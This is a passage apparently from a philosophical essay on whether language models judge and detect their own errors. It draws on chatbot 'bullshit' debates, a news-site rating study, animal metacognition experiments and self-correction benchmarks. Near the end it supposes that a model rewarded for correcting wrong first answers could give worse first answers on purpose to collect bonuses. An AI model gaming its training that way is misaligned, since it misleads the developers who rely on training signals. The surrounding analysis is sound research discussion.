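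In Millikan's example of a bacterium, the standard comes instead from what its magnets did for its ancestors. The magnets can therefore misrepresent where the oxygen is, even though the bacterium cares about nothing. Anyone who accepts her account doesn't need caring to explain how a state can be false. Caring might still explain why a person bothers to check. But a system could presumably check its representations, and give up those that failed, without having anything at stake. I can't see what more such a system would need in order to take something to be true, though it would certainly lack other things that Smith valued.

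Smith also held that nobody can take an object to be an object without taking herself to be a knower. This resembles Davidson's claim that a believer must have the concept of belief, and the same doubts about young children apply to it. Mitchell, a computer scientist who knew Smith for over thirty years, thinks today's chatbots have no self for which anything could be at stake, but she presents this as her own view.

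### Bullshit and indifference to truth

In his 1986 essay "On Bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitting from lying. A liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without caring whether it is true. For example, a student who pretends to have read a book may say something correct about it by accident. According to Frankfurt, the student is hiding that he isn't trying to get the facts right.

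Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that chatbots produce at least the soft kind, because they are designed to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it, rather than accurate text. They are less confident about the hard kind, since it requires intentions. They also object to calling false outputs "hallucinations", because the word suggests that the system normally perceives the world and has misperceived it this time. They think connecting a model to a database doesn't solve the problem, because the model only uses the database to produce more convincing text.

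In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) replies that indifference to truth isn't enough for bullshit. An actor rehearsing a part doesn't care whether his lines are true, but he isn't bullshitting. Frankfurt's bullshitter has a further motive that threatens respect for truth, and Routledge says chatbots have no such motive. Hicks and his colleagues can answer that they defined soft bullshit without mentioning a motive. But on that definition, a machine that printed sentences at random would also produce soft bullshit, and the comparison with a dishonest student would be much weaker.

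Routledge also argues that something can track the truth without caring about it. A compass responds only to the earth's magnetic field, but it still helps a walker find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is the word that makes the sentence true. How closely probability tracks truth depends on the training data and fine-tuning. In a longer treatment, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge draws on philosophical theories of function to explain what language models do.

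Post-training can strengthen the connection with truth. Suppose that developers reward a model with 1 point for a correct answer, take away c points for a wrong one, and give 0 points for "I don't know". If p is the chance that the answer is correct, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p > c/(1 + c). If there is no penalty for errors, then even a wild guess is worth making. With a penalty of 3 points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. If a model is right in 55 per cent of the cases that look to it like the question about Australia, this training would favour "I don't know" over "Canberra". Its outputs would then depend partly on how likely they are to be false. Pretraining alone doesn't reward that, except where it happens to help predict the text.

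Judging doesn't require caring about truth for its own sake, so Hicks and his colleagues couldn't rule out judgment just by saying that such a model aims at points rather than truth. (The points also depend on what the graders accept, as in the earlier example of preference training.) A quiz contestant may care only about the prize money and still judge that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

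Even if chatbots bullshit, it doesn't follow that they don't judge, because Frankfurt's definition is about how people talk. A politician who bullshits about unemployment may know the figures but not let them affect what he says, so he has a judgment that doesn't guide his words. To know whether a model judges, we have to look at what leads to its outputs.

### Rating the news

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how models reach their verdicts by asking six of them to rate news websites. The models were Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. Each model received the text of a site's homepage and had to classify the site as reliable or unreliable, state its political leaning and supply keywords to explain the rating. The instructions didn't define "reliable"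 or give examples. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so chance played little part in the answers.

The researchers compared the results with ratings from NewsGuard, an organisation whose staff assess news sites for accuracy, transparency and editorial standards. The final sample contained 2,286 English-language sites, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They agreed less often on the reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini rated 32 per cent as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent.

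For 916 of the sites, Loru and colleagues also had credibility ratings from a second organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check. The models' verdicts often matched more than 90 per cent of the low and high credibility ratings, but they diverged on the medium-credibility sites. GPT-4o mini classified 75 per cent of these as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77 per cent, while Gemini divided them more evenly.

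Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so a model may confuse ordinary conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same words. They don't take the pattern to mean that the models have partisan preferences.

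The keywords are the main evidence for this kind of word association. For reliable sites, the models produced terms about neutrality and transparency, and two of them often gave "local news". For unreliable sites, they produced "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and picked out words from the homepages such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Keywords that summarised a site's contents were much the same for both groups, which suggests that the two groups cover similar topics and that the ratings depend more on how a site presents them.

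Loru and colleagues then gave the models only a site's web address. They measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the sites given a label that really deserve it, and R is the share of the sites deserving the label that receive it. Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. The GPT model scored 0.77 and 0.79, so reading the homepage hardly helped it.

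### Fifty people and a chain of agents

In the last part of the study, people and a model followed similar steps. Fifty Italian speakers without training in fact-checking chose five criteria from a list of six and ranked them by importance. Each person then looked at six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, scored the site on the chosen criteria and said whether it was reliable. The session took 15 to 20 minutes, which leaves about three minutes for each site.

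For comparison, the researchers built a chain of agents, each a copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash with its own job. One agent chose and ranked the criteria, two fetched the homepage and articles, five scored one criterion each, and a final agent gave the verdict. Some sites blocked the agents, so the comparison covers 27 of the 37 sites that people rated.

The agents identified every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable but often rejected reliable ones. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Of the sites that people called reliable, the agents called 77 per cent unreliable. Both groups nearly always put factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about who owns the site, which people rarely chose. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

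The agents' perfect record on unreliable sites is weak evidence by itself that they can tell reliable sites from unreliable ones, because a system that called every site unreliable would have the same record. The people's verdicts were unrelated to the experts', so the agents' disagreement with the people doesn't show that the agents were wrong.

### A different method or no judgment?

Loru and colleagues write in their abstract that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors", but in their closing section they state this as fact and add that models do not genuinely interpret context. One of them, Walter Quattrociocchi, goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, writing that a model cannot represent truth or form beliefs. He also describes fifty people and six models rating the same news sources, but in the published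 study only the Gemini agents did the same task as the people.

The experiment can't support such a strong claim. The models supplied keywords because their instructions required them. A NewsGuard employee who had to justify her rating in keywords might also write "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and no one would conclude that she had only associated words. We also don't know whether the keywords affected the ratings. To find out, researchers could insert "deep state" into the homepage of a careful local newspaper, or rewrite a conspiracy site in sober prose, and see whether the ratings changed. Loru and colleagues didn't run tests like these, and they call their keyword evidence indirect.

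The test with web addresses suggests that the models often relied on what they had learned about a site in training. People also rely on what they already know. A librarian who sees the name of a well-known newspaper can say that it is reliable without opening it, and her verdict is a judgment based on its reputation. The test is also evidence against the idea that words on the homepage produced the ratings, because the models did almost as well without the homepage.

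The human participants also didn't provide a clear example of the judgment that the models supposedly lacked. Loru and colleagues say that people who put accuracy first were probably reasoning about the content, but they cite other research for this and didn't measure it. They also say that people often rely on superficial cues, such as how fluent the writing is. If relying on such cues ruled out judgment, many participants would not have judged anything either.

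The study does show that the agents and the participants weighed the evidence differently. It also gives some reason to distrust a model's rating of a site that uses the vocabulary of less reliable ones. But two people can use different methods and both be judging, as a doctor and a faith healer may both judge that a patient is ill. To test for what Smith and Haugeland had in mind, the researchers would have had to confront a model with facts that contradicted its rating and see what it did next. (All six models also date from 2024 or early 2025 and answer without producing a reasoning trace first, so the results may not carry over to newer ones.)

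### "It only predicts tokens"

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) present the general theory behind these claims in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide human judgment into seven stages and argue that language models differ from people at every one. People perceive the world, make sense of situations, draw on memories and concepts, have emotions and goals, reason about causes, notice their own uncertainty, and judge in light of their values. At the corresponding stages, models receive text, split it into tokens and calculate with statistical associations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the resulting danger "epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and the user feels that she knows something without having judged it. They say this can happen even when the answer is right.

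They don't think the usual remedies help much. They argue that post-training on human ratings makes a model behave as if it had preferences without giving it any. Search tools and databases, in their view, make its answers more convincing but don't give it beliefs.

Only some of the seven differences matter for whether an output could be a false judgment. Lacking values or any fear for one's reputation falls under the ethical part of Smith's standard, and the swindler example showed that someone can judge without meeting much of that part. The comparison at the second stage is also uneven, because it compares a person's finished understanding of a scene with the first thing software does to a text. The human eye also breaks a scene into separate signals before the person sees a chair.

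Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their central argument on how a model generates text. They describe this process as a random walk on a graph, a network of points joined by lines. The points are tokens, and each line has a probability that depends on the text so far. An answer is a path through the graph. Since nothing in this description mentions truth, they conclude that a model has no internal basis for treating true and false continuations differently, and that a "conclusion" is only the place where a path stops.

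The random-walk account accurately describes how software picks tokens, but it takes the probabilities as given, and the dispute is about where they come from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, sequences of ten tokens. No network could store a separate list of probabilities for each sequence, so it has to compute the probabilities from what it has learned. The random walk would look the same whether that computation used only superficial associations between words or used states that keep track of which city is Australia's capital.

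We could describe a person at a keyboard in the same way. Given what she has typed so far, there is some probability that her next word will be "Canberra", and her finished answer is a path through the possible words. This description leaves out whether she knows what Australia's capital is, but she may still know it. Likewise, "It only predicts tokens" describes how a model produces an output but leaves open what the output amounts to, much as Frege's remark about the eddy in the river left open whether anyone was thinking. Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy is a closely related mistake.

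Quattrociocchi and colleagues can fairly reply that the typist has a life outside her typing. We have seen people look things up, act on what they find and regret their mistakes, so we have reasons to think that her words come from more than probabilities. We would need other reasons to think the same of a model. This is a good argument for not assuming that models judge, but it doesn't establish that they can't.

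Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that people can withhold judgment, whereas a model must always produce something. A model does have to produce a token, but that token can be the first word of "I don't know". They regard such words as mere wording, with no internal signal of confidence behind them. Only measurements of what happens inside the network can confirm or refute that claim.

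## Experiments on error detection in animals

An animal can't say that it is unsure or was wrong, so psychologists who want to know whether it notices its mistakes have to work out what it would do differently if it did. The philosopher Colin Allen used this approach to turn the idea that a thinker must recognise error into something experiments could test.

### Allen's three criteria

Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, argues that we can reasonably attribute a concept of X, such as the concept of a tree, to an animal that meets three criteria:

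1. It systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs.
2. It can detect some of its own errors in discriminating them.
3. It can learn to discriminate them better as a result of detecting those errors.

Pigeons that sort pictures by whether they contain trees meet the first criterion. Richard Herrnstein and colleagues' 1976 experiments included near misses such as celery and a vine climbing a wall. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, object that a person could learn to pick out distributors from other car engine parts by their shape without knowing what a distributor is. Someone who knows what distributors do can accept one with an unusual shape and reject a lookalike. Allen and Hauser call this recognising something *as* an X, which takes more than reacting to the features that Xs usually have.

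An animal can detect an error only if it has something to compare its response with. Some ants carry their dead out of the nest. They recognize the dead only by an acid that corpses give off, so they treat a live ant smeared with the acid as dead, and they have no other standard that could show them their mistake. Allen argues that an animal that detects its errors must have an internal standard, which represents the world independently of the animal's current perceptions. Unlike Davidson, he doesn't think the animal needs language.

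Allen says that his criteria provide good grounds for attributing a concept to an animal but don't define what having one is. He compares them to a victim's blood on a pair of socks. The blood is a reason to suspect the socks' owner of murder, but bloody socks aren't what makes someone a murderer, and an innocent person might have them. An animal could likewise meet all three criteria without having the concept, or have the concept without meeting them.

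Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, thinks the comparison fails. We know what a murder is before anyone finds the socks, but we have no settled idea of what it would be for an animal without language to have a concept. Observation can show whether an animal meets each criterion, but not whether an animal that meets them should be credited with a concept, so Allen is proposing how to use the word. Parellada therefore reads the criteria as sufficient conditions. On his reading, anything that met all three would have the concept, while Allen could still cite other evidence against it.

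Parellada applies the criteria to vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Young vervets sometimes give the wrong call and improve as they grow up, and Parellada takes this to show that they detect their errors. But a young monkey could improve by watching how adults respond to its calls, without registering that a call was wrong. Researchers need more control than they have in the wild to separate these explanations.

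### Declining to answer

In most laboratory experiments, the experimenters let an animal decline some trials and check whether it declines those it would probably get wrong. This is slightly different from Allen's second criterion. The psychologist J. David Smith began this research in 1995 with a dolphin, as Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) recount in *Animal Metacognition* (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). The dolphin had to make one response to a tone of 2,100 hertz and another to any lower tone. It could instead exchange the trial for an easier one, and it did so most often when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz. It also swam fast to the response paddles on easy trials but hesitated on hard ones.

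In later experiments, rhesus monkeys did a similar task on a screen. A monkey saw a box of randomly scattered lit pixels and had to use a joystick to move a cursor to "S" if the box was sparse or "D" if it was dense. Correct answers earned food, and errors brought a buzzer and a 20-second wait. The monkey could also move the cursor to a "?" to skip the trial. The monkeys tended to skip boxes near the border between sparse and dense, which were the hardest to classify.

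Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, gave rats a similar option. On each trial, a rat heard a noise. One lever was correct if the noise lasted 2 to 3.62 seconds, and the other if it lasted 4.42 to 8 seconds. Before the levers appeared, the rat could poke its nose into one hole to take the test or another to decline it. The correct lever earned six food pellets, the wrong lever none, and declining three. On about a third of the trials, the rat had to take the test.

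These forced trials help to show whether an animal is declining the right tests. Suppose that a rat can tell how long a difficult noise was on half the trials and has to guess on the rest. If it must always answer, its accuracy will be

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

If the animal declines tests at random, it will still be right on 75 per cent of the tests it takes, but if it declines exactly when it would have to guess, it will be right on all of them.

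Foote and Crystal found that three of their eight rats declined difficult tests more often than easy ones, and did better on difficult tests they had chosen than on those they were forced to take. A blog post also called *Metacognition in the Rat* estimates from the published charts that accuracy on the hardest noises was about 75 per cent on chosen tests and just under 50 per cent on forced ones. The other five rats took nearly every test, and Foote and Crystal concluded that they probably hadn't learned how the holes worked.

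According to the post, the five rats had nothing to gain by declining the test. Declining earned a rat 3 pellets, while taking the test earned 6 if it chose correctly and none if it didn't, so even guessing between the two levers earned 3 on average. A rat could therefore have noticed its uncertainty and still taken every test.

### A habit that looks like doubt

The same post offers an explanation that doesn't involve the animals knowing they are uncertain. The three rats may have learned to sort noises into short, medium and long, and to decline after a medium one. On forced trials with a medium noise, they would have had to press a lever at random, which would explain why they were right about half the time. A monkey could likewise learn to choose "?" for middling boxes, much as a child learns to say "orange" for colours between red and yellow.

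In 2008 J. David Smith and his colleagues showed that even a third category isn't necessary. In their model, each possible response has a strength that depends on how the stimulus seems to the animal, and the strongest response wins. Suppose that a noise can seem to lie anywhere from 0, clearly short, to 10, clearly long. If a noise seems to be at x, the strengths of the two lever responses might be

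short: e^(−0.3x)

long: e^(−0.3(10 − x)).

Suppose also that past rewards have given the response of declining a strength of 0.3, however long the noise seems. At x = 1, "short" is the strongest response, at 0.74. At x = 5, both lever responses have a strength of only 0.22, so the animal declines.

On this model, animals will also do worse on forced tests. A difficult short noise might seem to be at 3 on one trial, and the rat will press the correct lever. On another trial the same noise might seem to be at 5.5, where "long" is slightly stronger than "short". A rat that can decline the test will do so, but a rat that must answer will press the wrong lever. The tests that a rat chooses to take therefore leave out many trials that it would have got wrong, although nothing in the rat represents a risk of error.

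In *Metacognition in Animals* (2009), Crystal and Foote accepted that the model explained their own results. They later let rats replay a noise before answering, and the mixed results made them doubt their earlier conclusion. More recent work hasn't settled the question. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (2023), rats looked behind them more often when a task required information from there, but in *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* (2023), none of the four rats sought information in advance.

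### Experiments designed to exclude habit

Researchers can test whether "?" is a habitual response to middling stimuli by giving animals tasks with no such stimuli. In one experiment, two monkeys saw two boxes of pixels and had to indicate whether they were equally dense. The experimenters varied the boxes' overall density, so no particular box was a cue to skip the trial. The monkeys skipped mainly when they could barely tell whether the densities differed, and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of people doing the same task.

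Robert Hampton tested memory in monkeys. The monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a test in which they had to find that picture among others. A correct answer earned a peanut, and declining the test earned a less tasty pellet. Hampton reused the same few pictures as right and wrong answers, so the monkeys couldn't learn to decline whenever they saw a particular picture. They declined more often after long delays, and also when Hampton hadn't shown them a picture.

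Other researchers tried to remove the influence of rewards. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys classified boxes in blocks of four trials. The monkeys received their food only after each block, followed by all their penalties, so they couldn't tell which answer had earned what. One of the two monkeys still used "?" in a consistent way. In another experiment, monkeys judged whether a screen had more or fewer dots than a certain number. Skipping a trial brought no food or hint and only led to the next trial, but the monkeys still skipped the hardest trials most often.

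Beran, Smith and colleagues tested the habit explanation more directly with six capuchin monkeys in *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses*. In one task, the capuchins could earn food by choosing "middle" for boxes of middling density, and they learned this easily. In another, they could skip the same boxes but hardly ever did. When the experimenters raised the penalty for errors to 90 seconds, five of the six still hardly ever skipped. If skipping were just a learned response to middling boxes, they should have been able to learn it. However, choosing "middle" earned food and skipping didn't, so the rewards may explain part of the difference.

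Crystal and Foote think the response-strength model can explain most of the other results. A memory fades with time, so a monkey could take the test when its memory of the picture is strong and decline when it is weak, without knowing that it has forgotten. If Hampton shows no picture, the monkey has only a very faint memory of one from an earlier trial. Monkeys may choose "?" even when it earns no food, because similar joystick movements earned food before and because skipping a likely error avoids a long wait for the next chance of food.

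Smith and colleagues reply that skipping gets food sooner only if the monkey skips the right trials. They argue that it must therefore already have some way to tell which trials are risky, so metacognition is guiding the associative learning. But the model also predicts skipping on the hard trials, because the other responses are weak on those trials. The reply works only if skipping because the other responses are weak already counts as monitoring one's uncertainty, which Crystal and Foote deny.

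The dispute continues. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, asks those who favor metacognitive explanations to build a working model of metacognition, so that researchers can look for results that only that model predicts. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024) nevertheless finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories.

Even if the monkeys knew when they were uncertain, it wouldn't follow that they detected errors. The experimenters used 26 levels of density and counted levels 1 to 13 as sparse, but the monkey with the delayed rewards switched from "sparse" to "dense" at about level 9. It skipped trials at levels 6 and 13 equally often, although it was right 95 per cent of the time at level 6 and only 24 per cent at level 13. Smith and colleagues see this as evidence that rewards didn't determine when it skipped. But the monkey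 also gave little sign of noticing that it was usually wrong at level 13.

Animals come closer to meeting Allen's second criterion when they assess an answer they have already given than when they skip a question. In *Confidence Judgments by Humans and Rhesus Monkeys*, Shields, Smith and colleagues (2005) had monkeys classify boxes without feedback and then rate how likely they were to have been right. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a similar study in which monkeys placed high bets more often after correct answers than after errors. But Allen's third criterion also requires the animal to classify boxes better afterwards because it has noticed its errors.

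### Is detecting an error only another discrimination?

A monkey that bets low after its errors is sorting its own responses into right and wrong, much as it sorted the boxes into sparse and dense. If sorting boxes isn't enough for judgment, it isn't obvious why sorting responses should be. We could also require the monkey to detect errors in how it sorts its responses, but then the same question would arise about that ability.

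One answer is that there is no important difference, because a faint memory or a feeling of hesitation is a stimulus inside the animal, and the animal learns to respond to it as it would to a light. Smith and colleagues object that the same reasoning would turn even a person's conscious doubts into responses to stimuli. If someone said that a proof of God's existence might be circular, nobody would think that calling her doubt a stimulus explained it. The objection shows that the word "stimulus" can be applied too broadly, but it doesn't show that a monkey's hesitation is like her doubt.

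Crystal and Foote distinguish metacognition from other responses to internal states by what the animal represents. A primary representation is about something in the world, such as a picture, and a secondary representation is about a primary one. A monkey has metacognition only if it represents its own memory as missing or unreliable. Responding to an internal state is not enough, because a hungry animal does that when it looks for food. The distinction is clear but hard to test, since a weak memory can cause an animal to decline a memory test whether or not it represents the memory as weak.

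Ferrigno et al. (2019) found that monkeys' confidence depended partly on conspicuous features of what they saw, as human confidence does. If relying on such superficial cues ruled out knowledge of one's own uncertainty, people would often lack that knowledge too.

Allen's third criterion suggests looking at whether an animal uses the errors it detects to discriminate better. A smoke alarm that beeps when its battery is low detects a fault in itself, but it doesn't become any better at detecting smoke. An animal that learned from its errors would use its ability to detect them to improve another discrimination. Simple machines can do this too. A thermostat with two thermometers could adjust one whenever it disagreed with the other. It would discriminate temperatures, detect some of its errors and become more accurate as a result, yet few people would say that it has the concept of warmth.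 This is a problem for Parellada's reading of the criteria as sufficient conditions. Allen can say that meeting the criteria is evidence of a concept, but that the evidence is misleading here because we know how the thermostat works and don't need a concept to explain it.

Brandom would ask for more than better sorting, since he thinks withdrawing a claim also means giving up whatever depended on it. We could look for something similar in an animal without requiring it to speak. For example, unlike a thermostat, which only adjusts a reading, an ape that discovered its mistake about which box held food might also stop guarding that box from other apes.

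Error detection is a kind of discrimination, but it may also be error recognition. A proofreader who marks a spelling mistake is doing both. She compares the word with a standard, corrects it, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. Whether an animal recognises an error depends on what standard it uses and what else changes when it finds one.

### Applying the criteria to language models

Suppose we want to use Allen's criteria to test whether a language model has the concept of a capital city. To meet the first criterion, the model would have to distinguish capitals from other cities however we worded the question. The test would need near misses like Herrnstein's celery, because a model that always chose a country's largest city would be right about France but wrong about Australia and Turkey.

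For the second criterion, the model would have to pick out its own wrong answers without help. The tester would need to ask "Are you sure?" after correct answers as well as wrong ones, because the question would otherwise give the mistake away. Suppose that a model gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong, and then withdraws all 100 answers. It has withdrawn every error but hasn't detected any. A simple measure of detection is

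P(withdraws | wrong) − P(withdraws | right),

which here is 1 − 1 = 0. If the model had withdrawn 15 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, the result would be 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65.

The model could still be relying on something like the rats' "medium" category. For example, it might withdraw any answer about an obscure country, and catch many errors without noticing anything wrong with a particular answer. To rule this out, the tester could ask the same question many times at a temperature that produces both "Sydney" and "Canberra", and see whether the model withdraws "Sydney" more often than "Canberra". A separate test could copy Foote and Crystal's forced trials by allowing "I don't know" in some conversations and forbidding it in others.

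The puzzle about discrimination is harder to avoid with a language model than with a monkey. The monkey looks at boxes of pixels and responds by moving a joystick, whereas a model's answer is text, which the model processes like any other text. When it withdraws "Sydney", it may just be classifying a sentence as false, as it would if somebody else had written it. The tester could present the same answers as another person's and compare the results. If the model caught just as many errors, the test would show that it can tell true sentences from false ones, but not that it has a special way of monitoring its own answers. People sometimes find their own mistakes in the same way, by rereading old notes.

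The third criterion requires the model to improve because it detected its errors. Since its weights stay fixed during ordinary use, the improvement would have to appear later in the conversation, carry over through stored notes, or come from further training. After the model withdraws the answer "Sydney", a tester could ask it for the capitals of Turkey and Brazil, which aren't those countries' largest cities either. The tester could ask a second copy the same questions, without any earlier withdrawal, to see whether the withdrawal made a difference. Further training would count only if the model improved because it detected its own errors. If human graders found the mistakes and supplied the right answers, the model might improve without having detected anything.

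## Tests of whether models detect their own errors

The simplest way to test whether a model detects its own errors is to give it questions the tester has an answer key for, ask it to check its answers, and count what it changes. Researchers call the revision intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no search results, hints or other new facts with the request. Such experiments come close to testing Allen's requirement that a creature detect some of its own errors. The results are easy to misread, because a model can change many answers without detecting any errors.

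### Why a changed answer is not enough

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 80 right. When the tester asks it to check them all, it changes 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the 80 right ones, so it ends with

80 + 15 − 12 = 83

right answers. Another model starts from the same score but changes half the answers in each group. It repairs 10 mistakes, spoils 40 right answers and ends with 50. It gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, so it detected nothing. Subtracting the share of right answers changed from the share of wrong ones, as in the test about capital cities, gives 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 for the model that ended with 83 and 0 for the other.

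The final score can hide this difference. Let a be the share of answers that were right at the start, w the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and r the share of right answers that it spoils. Checking then changes the score by

(1 − a)w − ar.

A model that starts with 900 right answers out of 1,000, with w = 0.75 and r = 0.15 as before, corrects 75 answers and spoils 135. Its accuracy falls from 90 to 84 per cent, although it tells its wrong answers from its right ones as well as the model that improved. Conversely, a model that starts with 30 right answers out of 100 and changes half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones ends with 50 right, without having detected any errors.

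### Early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true. Agolli's *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites this work as showing that models can assess this with some reliability. It also gives a figure from a later study by Orgad and colleagues, in which one model's assessments of its answers had an AUROC of 0.74. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random ratings would score 0.5.

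In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that when models reviewed and revised their reasoning without outside help, accuracy generally didn't improve and sometimes fell. Some earlier successes had depended on an answer key that told the model when to stop revising. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and is allowed to revise only the 20 answers that the key marks as wrong. If it corrects 10 of them, its score rises to 90 even though it hasn't detected any of the errors itself.

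Huang's result doesn't contradict Kadavath's. A model's doubts can fall mostly on its wrong answers and still lower its score, as with the model that started at 90 per cent. Agolli describes another way reliable self-assessment can do harm. He imagines 1,000 conclusions that a critic has challenged. The agent's self-assessment is right about 920 of them, but the agent keeps 101 that its self-assessment rejects, because the process that decides what to keep has information the self-assessment lacks. Of these, 57 rest on sound reasoning. Making the agent drop everything its self-assessment rejects would therefore remove 57 good conclusions along with 44 bad ones. Agolli offers this as a possibility and says nobody has shown that any current model works this way.

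### The same mistake from the user and from the model

A model that fails to correct a mistake may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by presenting the same mistake in two ways. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui inserts the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The wrong answer is worded identically in both versions, and only the label that attributes it to the user or the model differs.

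Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake inserted in the working, and 448 problems with mistakes that language models had really made. He tested 14 open models that answer without a reasoning trace. For each model, he calculated a "blind spot":

1 − P(right in the end | mistake in model's reply) / P(right in the end | mistake in user's message).

If a model reached the right answer in 60 per cent of cases when the mistake was the user's, but in 21 per cent when the mistake was in its own reply, its blind spot would be 65 per cent. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models on which the test could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

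Ignorance can't explain why a model corrects "1 + 1 is 3" for a user and lets it stand in its own reply. The models also did worse when the answer was labeled as theirs, which counts against the idea that they have a special way of monitoring their own answers. But Tsui had inserted the mistakes into their replies. A model that ends its reply after "The answer is 3" may only be continuing a text that looks finished, and may never have taken 3 to be the answer. When the mistake is in the user's message, a model can reach the right answer by solving the problem afresh, without noticing the mistake. But Tsui found that models used more words such as "However" and "Wait" in response to users' mistakes, which suggests that they were often responding to the mistake itself.

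Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. He treats this figure as a lower bound on how many of their own mistakes the models had the knowledge to catch. The models missed about nine in ten whether the mistakes were presented as their own or as a user's, perhaps because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer correctly often lacks the knowledge to see that its answer is wrong. The large blind spot is therefore weak evidence of how often a model in ordinary use overlooks a mistake it could have found.

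### Reasoning models and the word "Wait"

By contrast, models that produce a reasoning trace had small blind spots on this test. Some blind spots were negative, meaning that the model did better when the mistake was in its own reply than when it was in a user's message. A version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights, trained on reasoning traces, recovered from 91.6 per cent of the mistakes in its own working on the school problems and 88.9 per cent of the same mistakes in a user's message.

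Tsui produced much of this effect in the other models by adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7 per cent of cases, and in 86.8 per cent when Tsui added "Wait". With the reasoning mode on and nothing added, it did so in 84.3 per cent. "Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have had what they needed to find the right answer.

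Every answer in these experiments contained a mistake, though, so the figures don't show how often "Wait" leads a model to abandon a right answer. A test of detection needs that rate too. If it were high, the word would be prompting the model to change its answer whether or not anything was wrong. Blind changes alone can't explain the results on the mathematics problems, because each problem has many possible wrong answers and the models usually reached the right one. But they might have reached it by solving the problem again from the start, without finding the mistake in the first attempt.

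The word "Wait" in a reasoning trace is also weak evidence that a model has found an error. Tsui counted such words in the texts that developers use for post-training. The typical example contained none in the collections meant for ordinary chat models, but 30 and 170 in two collections of reasoning traces. Many of those 170 words presumably introduce checks that find nothing wrong, since a trace is unlikely to contain 170 mistakes. Researchers could test whether errors prompt a model to write "Wait" by inserting mistakes into some traces, leaving others intact, and comparing how soon the word appears.

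### Training on corrections

The differences in training data led Tsui to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 5,306 traces that contained errors and corrections. Its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. The model also improved on mathematics problems, although more than 98 per cent of the traces came from sources other than mathematics. It had apparently learned a general habit of going back over its work rather than new facts.

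Other models had written those traces. A developer can also train a model on its own revisions, and Tsui mentions that Kumar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. In the simplest form of this training, a model produces many attempts at a problem, software checks each final answer against an answer key, and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable. Some successful attempts will contain a wrong step that the model later corrected, so the training also strengthens whatever produced the correction.

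The answer key provides information about errors during training, but it isn't used when the finished model answers a new question. If the model then revises its wrong answers more often than its right ones, it has detected errors by itself, however it learned to do so, just as people can check their own sums after learning from teachers who marked them. But if training gives a bonus for turning a wrong first answer into a right one, the model could earn more bonuses by giving worse first answers. Its corrections would then look like detected errors even though it had not actually been mistaken. A tester can check whether first answers get worse during training.

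### Yielding to pressure

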